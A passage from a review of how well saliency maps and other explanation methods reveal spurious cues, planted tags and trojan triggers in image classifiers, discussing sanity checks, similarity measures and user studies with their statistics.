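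*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies a more basic problem. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise every time would pass with an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. Gradient maps contain a lot of noise, which may account for some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights.

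They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and an accurate map will leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation. They saw this when they randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections copy activations past some of the layers, the class scores still correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer, so an accurate map of that network should also have stayed similar.

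Guided backpropagation, the clearest failure in 2018, did substantially better than gradient maps and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues used a different test. They blurred parts of an image in the order of importance that each map gave, and recorded how the network's output changed.

These objections weaken the randomisation test as a way of ranking methods. They are a weaker defence of a map that stays the same when every weight is random, because no trained lower layers are left to explain the similarity. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, presents a more interpretable type of image classifier and reports that its maps change greatly when the weights are randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but a map of random noise would change just as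 much.

### Three measures for a planted signal

A planted signal allows a more direct test, since the experimenter knows what an ideal map would look like. Adebayo and colleagues in their 2022 study computed maps for flawed and normal models, whose reliance on the signal they had already checked, and used images both with and without the signal. They defined three measures:

- *Known-signal detection* is the similarity between a flawed model's map of a tagged image and the ideal map, in which only the tag has any importance.
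- *Cause for concern* is the similarity between a flawed and a normal model's maps of the same untagged image. If it is high, the flawed model's map will give an engineer little reason to worry.
- *False alarm* is the similarity between a flawed and a normal model's maps of the same tagged image. If it is high, the normal model will look flawed too. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map.

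They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 if the images are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two images of random noise score below 0.001.

The ideal map for a model that relies on the tag would highlight the tag. When a flawed model was given a tagged hand X-ray, its map had a similarity to this ideal of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, so the tag was in the map at least to a moderate degree. But when a normal model was given a tagged X-ray, its map still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal. The table gives these figures for all three of Adebayo and colleagues' tasks.

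| Similarity to the ideal map, tagged images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, flawed model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal model | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, flawed model | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, normal model | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds, flawed model | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
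| Dog breeds, normal model | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

To identify a flawed model, an engineer needs its maps to score differently from a normal model's, so high scores for flawed models are not enough on their own. On hand X-rays the difference is between 0.09 and 0.21, but on knee X-rays it shrinks to 0.01 for SmoothGrad. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient map is closer to the ideal map than the flawed model's. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in a single dog picture would have almost no basis for telling which kind of model produced the map.

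The direct comparison of the two models supports the same conclusion. Their maps of the same tagged hand X-ray had a similarity of 0.51 to 0.68, which is moderate by the rule of thumb. For the blurred background, the one signal that does not look foreign, all four methods performed poorly on every measure.

### Why the image has to contain the signal

A map of an untagged image is unlikely to reveal the tag. Suppose the flawed network contains a unit that detects the letters "MGH". On an X-ray with an empty corner, the unit's weighted sum is negative, so the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero. The unit therefore adds nothing to the corner's saliency, even though pasting the tag there would change the prediction.

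Other units might respond faintly to the corner, and the map might then show a bright patch on empty film. The engineer would still have to work out from that patch that the network detects hospital tags, because a map assigns credit only to things in the image and this image has no tag.

On untagged hand X-rays, the cause-for-concern score, which is the similarity between the flawed model's maps and the normal model's, was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. A low score means that the maps differ, but two sound networks trained from different random seeds can also produce different maps. A difference is useful only if it suggests what is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal in this way.

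### What structural similarity rewards

All of these figures depend on SSIM, which is a rather poor yardstick for the question. For a patch of map A and the same patch of map B, the index is:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of the patch, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance between the two maps. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole map is the average over all patches.

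If both maps are blank in a patch, every μ and σ is zero and the patch scores exactly 1. The ideal map is blank except on the tag. If the tag covers 5 per cent of the image, a completely blank map would score about 0.95 against the ideal, even though it omits the tag.

A noisy map has the opposite problem. The ideal map's background has no variance, so its covariance with the other map is zero there, and any noise in the other map increases the denominator. With the usual constants, noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range is enough to bring a background patch's score below 0.1. The overall score could therefore be low even if the tag were by far the brightest thing in the map and obvious to anyone looking at it.

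This may explain some of guided backpropagation's lead. It tends to produce clean outlines, and it had the highest score on every measure in all three tasks, including the ones where a high score is a bad sign. Its 0.81 on hand X-rays might therefore be due as much to dark backgrounds as to the tag. The sanity checks have the opposite problem, because low similarity counts as a good result. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance is not negative, the expected index is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise.

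Comparing a flawed and a normal model on the same images avoids part of this problem, because a method's usual level of noise affects both scores. The gaps between the table's rows are therefore more informative than the scores, but they don't measure how visible the difference would be to a person.

### Sixteen methods and a trojan trigger

Another option, which requires only one network, is to score a map against the signal's position. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with trojans in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, before testing synthesised images on people. They contrast their design with Denain and Steinhardt's *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), which needed several networks because it compared attributions from clean and buggy models. Denain and Steinhardt concluded, in their subtitle, that transparency methods "struggle to detect anomalous behavior".

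To plant a trojan, Casper and colleagues pasted a small picture, such as a smiley or a strawberry, into one in every 3,000 training images and gave those images a wrong label. They blurred the picture's edges so that the network could not simply learn to react to a sharp border. Adding one of these pictures to a suitable new image made the main network, ResNet-50, produce the planted output 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

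They then took 100 images with triggers and computed maps with 16 attribution methods from a standard software library. For each image they also made a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The score was the pixel-by-pixel correlation between the map and the mask. They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and included an edge detector as a baseline.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Plain gradient maps, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The other ten methods did not improve on the edge detector, which has no access to the network, even though the images contained the trigger and the networks reacted to it very strongly.

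Except for plain gradient maps, the methods that did better all alter parts of the image and run the network again. This suits a trojan with a compact trigger, because covering the trigger removes the cause of the wrong output. It should work much less well for a signal spread over most of the image, like the differences between hospitals in chest X-rays. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, large features and combinations of features.

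Correlation with a filled-in mask can also understate how useful a map is. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a map might show only a four-pixel-wide outline of a 64-by-64-pixel trigger, with everything else black. Any viewer would see where the trigger was, but the correlation would be only about 0.47 because the inside of the square is missing. The edge detector's score is lowered for the same reason, so it remains a fair comparison for methods that mostly draw outlines.

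### Watermarks that carry no information

In the best-known success for saliency maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier of horses and cars. LRP passes a network's output score back through the layers and divides it among the units that contributed. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than the other, so the method seemed to have exposed a shortcut.

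Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They trained convolutional networks on each of three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue to the class. The third version had no watermarks.

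The networks trained on the confounded pictures learned to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly confounded pictures but fell to 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced pictures scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

The researchers then computed maps for new pictures, with and without the watermark, using five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution and two variants of LRP. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. A value of 1 means that the two averages were equal.

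The ratio was typically about 2 for all three kinds of network when the watermark was present, and about 1 when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test picture accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had learned from confounded or balanced pictures accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent. The confounded networks gave the watermark slightly more importance on average, but the difference was far too small to notice from a few maps. An edge filter with no access to the network produced a similar pattern.

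In pictures without a watermark, the maps gave about average importance to the space where it would have been. The watermark always appeared in the same place, so for a confounded network an empty space there was a clue that the animal was a cat. If maps showed which areas are informative, that space should have stood out.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, meaning high brightness or contrast in the test picture, drives these maps far more than anything the network has learned. They tested this by reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermarked area now received less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients behaved the same way for the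 confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

In a further experiment, the researchers lightened or darkened whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted to the changes only for networks that had learned to use lightness, as an accurate method should.

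The watermark result is strong evidence against reading a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, but the study may understate how much the maps depend on the model. A watermark can impair a network's performance even if the network has never seen one before. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded pictures, so maps that highlighted the watermark were not entirely wrong. Networks trained on balanced pictures may also use the watermark harmlessly, to work out what the animal underneath looks like. Finally, the ratio ignores signs, which were the part of integrated gradients that responded to the weights in 2018. A signed map might have shown the watermark pushing a confounded network consistently towards "dog".

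The confounding was also milder than in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose flawed models nearly always followed the tag. A network that relies more on the watermark might give it more importance. Clark and colleagues tested only one common type of convolutional network, with every method on its default settings.

Their finding also affects which signal to plant. A conspicuous tag makes any map that favours conspicuous things look more accurate than it is, and so does an artificial lesion that stands out in a medical image. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative feature blends in with its surroundings. Of the signals described so far, the blurred background comes closest, because blurring removes contrast instead of adding it. It is also the only one that every attribution method showed poorly.

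## Whether people find a hidden flaw in a classifier from saliency maps

A saliency map that reflects the model only roughly might still be enough for an attentive viewer to find a flaw, so the maps have to be tested with people. The best-known evidence that people can find a hidden flaw this way comes from a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who tested 27 graduate students with a deliberately flawed classifier.

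### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The students had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no maps. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student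 had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a change as large as the one in the second row. The totals don't show how many students changed their answers in each direction, but at most two can have named snow before and not afterwards. Even if two did, an exact test on the changes gives a p-value of about 0.002. The evidence for the fall in trust is weaker, with a p-value between 0.02 and 0.09.

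In the second round, the students were given the maps but also saw the same ten photographs again, and repeating a question can prompt a more specific answer. The only two errors in those photographs both pointed to snow, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow on the first look. The study had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without maps, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from looking again.

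Every student also judged the same bad classifier, with no normal model for comparison, so the drop from ten to three might reflect growing suspicion of classifiers in general. The second row is better evidence, because suspicion alone would not make people name snow. But nobody knows how many students would have blamed snow after seeing maps of a sound wolf classifier, some of which would probably have highlighted a little snow too.

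The cue was also easy to describe. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these students because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations, so they were more like the informed participants in later studies than like an engineer who suspects nothing. The maps probably helped them name a large, familiar cue, but the experiment cannot show that maps help people tell a flawed model from a sound one.

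The same paper compares two text classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One learned from the original posts, including author names and header lines that predict the label only in that collection. The other learned from posts with many of these features removed. The first, flawed classifier was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3 per cent against 69.0).

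Crowdworkers saw up to six documents, each with the six words that mattered most to each classifier, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. One hundred people saw each type of explanation, and most chose correctly whichever type they saw. Again, no group worked without explanations, although anyone going by test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. Text also makes the task easier in one respect, because a highlighted header word is itself the cue, whereas a highlighted patch of an image may contain several possible cues.

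### Rating a classifier that relies on backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues added a normal model in their 2020 study. They recruited 54 people from a university mailing list to act as quality testers, and more than 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. The testers judged classifiers of ten dog breeds. They saw four breeds at a time, each with the photograph, the predicted breed and a gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients map.

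There were five model conditions:

- a normal model
- a model trained on images whose backgrounds had been swapped, so that beagles always appeared in a canyon, Saint Bernards by a waterfall, and so on
- a model trained on random labels
- a model whose last layer had been reset to random weights
- a normal model given breeds that it had never seen

The last three produce visibly wrong labels, and participants rejected them mainly for that reason. On the scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the model trained on random labels averaged 1.31 with SmoothGrad and 1.94 with integrated gradients. Checking accuracy on a test set would have exposed these faults without any map.

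The background model is the interesting case because its labels look right when each breed appears against its usual background. Participants gave the normal model a median rating of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. The background model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that participants were unsure about the background model but did not reject it outright. That is a fair description, since some ratings still recommended it. However, the study also concluded more generally that people fail to identify defective models from maps and rely on predictions instead, and this fits the background model less well than the others. A majority of participants gave unexpected highlights as a reason for their rating.

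The mean ratings, which Adebayo and colleagues give in an appendix, make the differences between the maps clearer.

| Mean rating | Normal model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.24 |

People rated the normal model at least one and a half points above the flawed one with two of the maps, but rated the flawed model slightly higher with integrated gradients.

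The large differences could come from the images rather than from the gradient and SmoothGrad maps. The testers saw the background model on images with swapped backgrounds, and a Saint Bernard pasted in front of a waterfall may make people suspicious even without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues describe no group that worked without a map, and their control is the normal model.

The integrated gradients row is evidence that the photographs alone don't explain the results. The design implies that participants saw the same photographs and predictions whichever map they had. If so, the odd backgrounds were visible in all three conditions, yet there was no gap between the two models with integrated gradients. This would mean that the choice of map affected how well people separated the models. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps may have helped, or the integrated gradients maps may have obscured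 something that people would have noticed without a map. The second explanation is plausible because integrated gradients maps readily trace whatever is in the picture. Only a comparison with a group that saw no maps could show which explanation is right.

### A comparison with no explanation at all

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had that group. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They saw one of four displays:

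- SmoothGrad maps
- concept scores from a method called TCAV
- the training images with the most influence on a prediction
- the model's predictions alone

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a class score depends on a concept that a person has chosen, such as floppy ears. The developer collects images that show the concept and fits a linear classifier to separate their activations inside the network from those of other images, which gives a direction in the network's internal representation. TCAV then tests how the class score responds when the activations move in that direction, and the result is shown as a labelled bar in a chart. For dogs, the ordinary concepts included ear shape, head type and colour, and a hospital tag can appear in the chart only if somebody thought to test for it.

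The third display ranks training images by influence, which is how much the model's error on the picture being examined would change if training had given that image more weight. If the picture has a tag and the model relies on it, many of the top-ranked images should also have the tag, but the viewer still has to notice that they share it.

Participants received explicit information about possible spurious signals or no such information. These are the median ratings.

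| | Normal, untold | Normal, told | Flawed, untold | Flawed, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues look mainly at the ratings for the flawed model. None of the groups that were not told about the signal rejected the model conclusively. Among the groups that were told, only the one with concept scores did so, with a median rating of 2. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who do not know what to look for, and that only concept scores work for people who do, provided the signal is visible.

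Told participants with concept scores rated the flawed model 2 and the normal model 3. Told participants with SmoothGrad rated them 3 and 4. Both groups rated the normal model one point higher, but the concept-score group rated both models one point lower than the SmoothGrad group did. In signal detection terms, that looks like a change in criterion with no visible change in sensitivity.

| Normal minus flawed | Untold | Told |
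|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 1 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 1 | 1 |
| Influential training images | 0 | 0 |
| Predictions only | 0 | −1 |

By this measure, SmoothGrad did as well as concept scores, and both did better than no explanation, even among people who had received no warning. People who saw only the predictions liked the flawed model at least as much as the normal one. This result also removes one worry left over from 2020, that the pictures themselves, rather than the saliency maps, might have made people like the flawed model less.

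The original reading has some merit. A company must decide whether to sell a classifier, and a median rating of 3 doesn't favour either choice. If the aim is to keep flawed models off the market, the group with a median of 2 came closest. But this group would not have clearly approved the normal model either, so its low rating of the flawed one may reflect a tendency to turn down most models.

Adebayo and colleagues compared each display with the control within each condition, and compared the displays with one another for each model separately. These tests can show that a display lowered the ratings of the flawed model. To show that it helped people distinguish the flawed model from the normal one, they would have needed to test whether it lowered the flawed model's ratings more than the normal model's.

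### How much a one-point gap is worth

Medians on a five-point scale can hardly support a firm conclusion either way. If each participant saw one display with one set of instructions, there were about 25 people in each group. Suppose 13 of them gave a 4 and 12 gave a 3. The median would be 4, but it would drop to 3 if one person changed a 4 to a 3.

Such gaps can be common even when a model's quality has no effect on its ratings. If exactly half of all potential participants would rate either model at 4 or above, two separate groups of 25 would have different medians half the time. The risk is smaller if a clear majority would rate on the same side of 4 or if the same people rate both models, but the table of medians does not show whether either is true.

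A median can also stay the same when opinion shifts a lot. If 13 of 25 people choose 3, the median is 3 whether the other 12 all choose 5 or all choose 1, but the mean is 3.96 in the first case and 2.04 in the second. The row of 3s for influential training images could therefore hide a real effect, although nothing suggests that it does.

Means would be more informative, but the comparison between displays would still be rather weak. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 and each of the four cells has 25 independent ratings. The difference between two gaps, say the gap for SmoothGrad and the gap for concept scores, then has a standard error of 1.1 × √(4/25), or 0.44 points. The study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if one display widened the gap by about 1.2 points more than the other. It would probably miss a half-point advantage for concept scores,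 even though an advantage of that size might matter in practice.

The medians support some modest conclusions. People who saw only the predictions showed no sign of preferring the normal model, as expected if the flawed model's labels looked right. People who saw SmoothGrad maps were on average undecided about the flawed model, whether or not they knew what to look for. This is much weaker than the confident diagnosis in the wolf and husky study, but it doesn't prove that the maps were useless. The comparison of the maps themselves is better evidence than these ratings for the claim that the maps are "ineffective" for unknown signals.

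### Looking for a trojan in clean images

In these studies, even the participants who weren't told about the flaw had someone to choose the pictures for them. A person who receives a network that may contain a trojan usually has only clean images, without the trigger. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) includes a small study of this situation. Fifteen people with a background in computer science and a basic knowledge of machine learning sorted networks into poisoned and clean. The networks came from TrojAI, a public collection for testing defences against trojans.

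The five participants who saw saliency maps of clean images were right 52 per cent of the time. The other two groups worked with images that a program had altered to change the network's prediction. These alterations can bring out colours or patterns resembling the trigger. One of these groups scored 68 per cent, and the other, which used the paper's proposed method, scored 89 per cent.

If about half of the networks were poisoned, the saliency group did no better than chance. As with the untagged X-rays, a saliency map of a clean image is unlikely to reveal the trigger, because the image doesn't contain it.

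The result needs some caution because each group had only five people. If every member of one group had beaten every member of another, an exact test on their ranks would give a respectable p-value of 0.008, but any overlap between the groups would quickly raise it. The groups also differed in more than the images they saw, because participants with altered images could test their suspicions by cutting out suspicious patches and using them to construct triggers. The low score is therefore weak evidence against saliency maps in general. It is better evidence that maps of clean images are the wrong tool for this search, and a group with maps of triggered images might have done much better.

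### Highlighted regions against a sorted grid of pictures

Someone with clean images and the model's outputs could also do without explanations and compare the pictures that the model scores high with those it scores low. Sixt and colleagues used this simple alternative in their study of invented block animals. Their grid showed 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from very confident predictions of one animal to very confident predictions of the other. Participants saw this grid, the counterfactuals or the extracted "concepts".

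The concept display resembles a saliency map, though none of these displays is one. Each row showed five pictures with the regions where the concept was active highlighted. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The table gives the percentage who judged correctly.

| Attribute (correct answer) | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
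| Colour (relevant) | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All attributes | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals did not help people significantly more than the plain grid, though they did help with legs and colour. People who used the concept display scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

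On average, about 37 per cent of participants judged a relevant attribute to be relevant, while about 75 per cent judged an irrelevant one to be relevant. That gives a d′ of about −1.0, compared with roughly 1.8 for the grid. A negative d′ means the display led people towards the wrong attributes, which is worse than giving them no information.

Participants' written answers suggest why. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. One reasoned that if leg position mattered, the highlights would cover only the legs and spine, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". This inference is sensible but leads to the wrong answer. Others realised that a highlighted animal might mean that colour, shape or rotation mattered, but could not tell which. Saliency maps share this weakness because they too can only show locations. The other difficulty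 is specific to this display, whose concepts correlated only weakly with the model's output (between 0.21 and 0.34).

Poor instruction is unlikely to explain why participants misread the display. They held academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Anyone who failed a comprehension test twice had to leave, so those who remained had shown that they understood the general idea.

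Counterfactuals failed less severely. When the program altered a picture to change the model's prediction, it also changed the background very slightly. A separate network measured that change at 0.045, against 0.662 for leg position and 0.440 for colour, the relevant features. Of the participants who mentioned the background, 29 saw no change and 21 did. Twelve of these 21 decided that the background must be relevant, and the other nine thought the change too small to matter.

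With every display, how participants reasoned affected how well they did. Some assumed that if colour were relevant, all the animals of one kind would have the same colour. Most of them missed the colour cue, which changed the classifier's decision only in ambiguous cases. People who thought in terms of "more likely" did better. Spurious cues in practice often have this kind of partial influence, so a short lesson on what a biased model looks like might help viewers as much as a better picture would.

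The study does not show how well an ordinary saliency map would have done. The overlap of colour and shape puts any method based on highlighting at a disadvantage, and a tag in a corner would have suited such a method better. The study does provide a demanding comparison, because people given only a grid of sorted pictures got four out of five answers right, and the grid requires no access to the network's internals.

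### Crowdworkers and the features of ImageNet

The strongest favourable evidence comes from a different task. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people to look at one feature at a time and decide whether it was part of the object, rather than whether a model was flawed. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train many image classifiers.

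Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 that they describe as robust, because it was trained partly on images altered to fool it. In such a network, the units in the last layer before the class scores often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five units with the highest products, which gave 1,160 pairs of a unit and a class.

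Five crowdworkers judged each combination. They saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, chosen from those the model assigned to the class, with a heatmap for each and versions that a program had altered to activate the unit still more. They also saw the class's name, its definition and three sample photographs. They then said whether the highlighted attribute belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence. A feature counted as spurious if the majority placed it outside the main object.

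By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". People without specialist training can evidently look at a set of heatmaps and report that the bright area is on the fingers rather than the plaster. Their answers gave Singla and Feizi a list of suspicious cues that nobody had to think of in advance, which answers one serious objection to concept scores.

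Taking the majority answer of five workers corrects for careless individuals. If each worker were right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But a majority vote does not correct for a picture that misleads everyone in the same way, as the concept display did to Sixt and colleagues' participants.

Singla and Feizi therefore checked whether the labels held for more photographs. They took the 65 photographs of each class that activated a unit most and asked crowdworkers to compare the five with the highest activations and the five with the lowest, again with heatmaps. The attribute carried over in 95 per cent of cases, so a label based on five photographs generally holds for many more. They also added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell. For the class "drake",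 adding noise to any of the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 by more than 40 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for any of the core regions.

The second check is valuable because it tests the model directly and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures. It shows that the classifier uses something in the region, but not necessarily what the workers had in mind, since noise over a patch of water destroys its colour, texture and any reflections at once.

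Nobody planted the features, so the study could not measure how many spurious ones the workers missed. Some of the 1,000 features that were not counted as spurious may have been spurious. The study also had no group that worked without heatmaps, so it did not measure how much the heatmaps helped. Wong and colleagues had earlier asked crowdworkers to name what several images had in common without highlighting any region. Singla and Feizi object that such images often share more than one attribute, which is a good reason to expect heatmaps to help.

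In Singla and Feizi's own examples, the heatmap alone was sometimes not enough. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires of a fence, and only the altered photograph showed clearly that the unit responded to the wires. Workers always saw the heatmaps, altered photographs and exemplars together, so the result applies to the three combined. Singla and Feizi expect the method to miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender.

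The workers had a much narrower job than the quality testers in the dog-breed studies. A program had already picked out the features that mattered for the class and found photographs that contained them. The workers only had to recognise what the heatmap highlighted and say whether it was part of the object. They did not have to judge the model itself. An engineer could likewise have a program do the search and ask people short questions about what it finds. Adding a few classes with planted cues to the 1,160 judgements would show how often workers catch a spurious feature and how often they mistake a valid feature for a spurious one.

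## Whether more accurate maps make people better at predicting the model

Many of the maps in these studies reflected the model only roughly, so an obvious remedy is to make them more accurate. Developers of attribution methods often score a new method on its correctness (how closely its maps match what drives the model's output) and treat a higher score as an improvement. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the maps help viewers more. One way to test this is forward simulation, in which people predict what the model will output. Someone who has learned from the maps what a classifier relies on should be able to predict its output for a new case.

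### Curves with a hidden peak or valley

Baer and colleagues showed four groups of people heatmaps and controlled how correct the heatmaps were. The 200 participants came from an online recruitment platform and had at least a bachelor's degree.

In each trial, a participant sees a jagged curve with a heatmap over it and predicts whether the AI will put the curve in class A or class B. The curve is a random walk of 200 points, each a small random step from the last, with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added. The peak or valley covers 30 points at a random position and has a height or depth of 1. With steps of 0.15, the walk typically drifts by about 0.8 over 30 points, so it contains many bumps and dips that look like the added peak or valley.

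The participant therefore needs the heatmap to find the right part of the curve, but the heatmap marks peaks and valleys in the same way, so it does not reveal the answer. The participant has to look at the highlighted stretch, see that the curve peaks there, and know that a peak means class A. After each of the first 20 trials, a screen shows the AI's choice so that participants can try to work out the rule. Only the next 20 trials, which give no feedback, count towards the score.

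One group's heatmaps were in exactly the right place. For the other groups, the program shifted each heatmap left or right until it covered 85 per cent of the feature (a shift of about 4 or 5 points), 70 per cent (about 9 points) or 55 per cent (about 13 or 14 points). All the heatmaps had the same kind of noise and smoothing, so they looked alike. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

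| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Compared with fully correct heatmaps, participants' accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70 per cent correctness (95 per cent confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower at 55 per cent (9.0 to 24.0). Accuracy was also 8.1 points lower at 70 per cent than at 85 per cent (1.9 to 14.2). The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, and the non-inferiority test showed no meaningful loss between 70 and 55 per cent.

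This is good evidence that correctness can matter, because the groups differed only in where the heatmap lay. Baer and colleagues also see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent, below which further errors make no difference, but the evidence for that is weaker. The estimated losses over the first two steps, 6.6 and 8.1 points, are about what a steady decline would produce. Accuracy then stops falling because it has almost reached chance. A further loss of 10 points from 54.4 per cent would have left people doing clearly worse than guessing, so the non-inferiority test was almost certain to give the result it did, and it does not show that people can tolerate a map that is 55 per cent correct.

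The direction of the shift may explain why a heatmap covering 70 per cent of the feature was nearly useless. A heatmap too far to the left of a peak shows mostly the rising side, as does one too far to the right of a valley. Participants could therefore see similar slopes highlighted in both classes and conclude that the shape was uninformative.

### Predicting the output and naming the rule

People who had fully correct heatmaps averaged 69 per cent, but their scores formed two clusters, one high and one near chance. Of these 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Nobody got more than 15 right when heatmap correctness was 70 or 55 per cent. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

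A fully correct map was thus not enough for many participants. Some seem to have had trouble with the format itself. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, not the shape of the curve. Six of them had fully correct heatmaps.

Participants' ability to predict the AI also did not always match their ability to say what it relied on. Of the 23 people who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. At 85 per cent correctness, 17 people named the rule, but only 8 of them got at least 16 trials right. Some participants may have recognised a shape they could not put into words, and the coders may have given some people credit for a lucky mention of "peaks". Still, an engineer who has to remove a spurious cue must know what it is, and a good score in forward simulation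 does not guarantee that.

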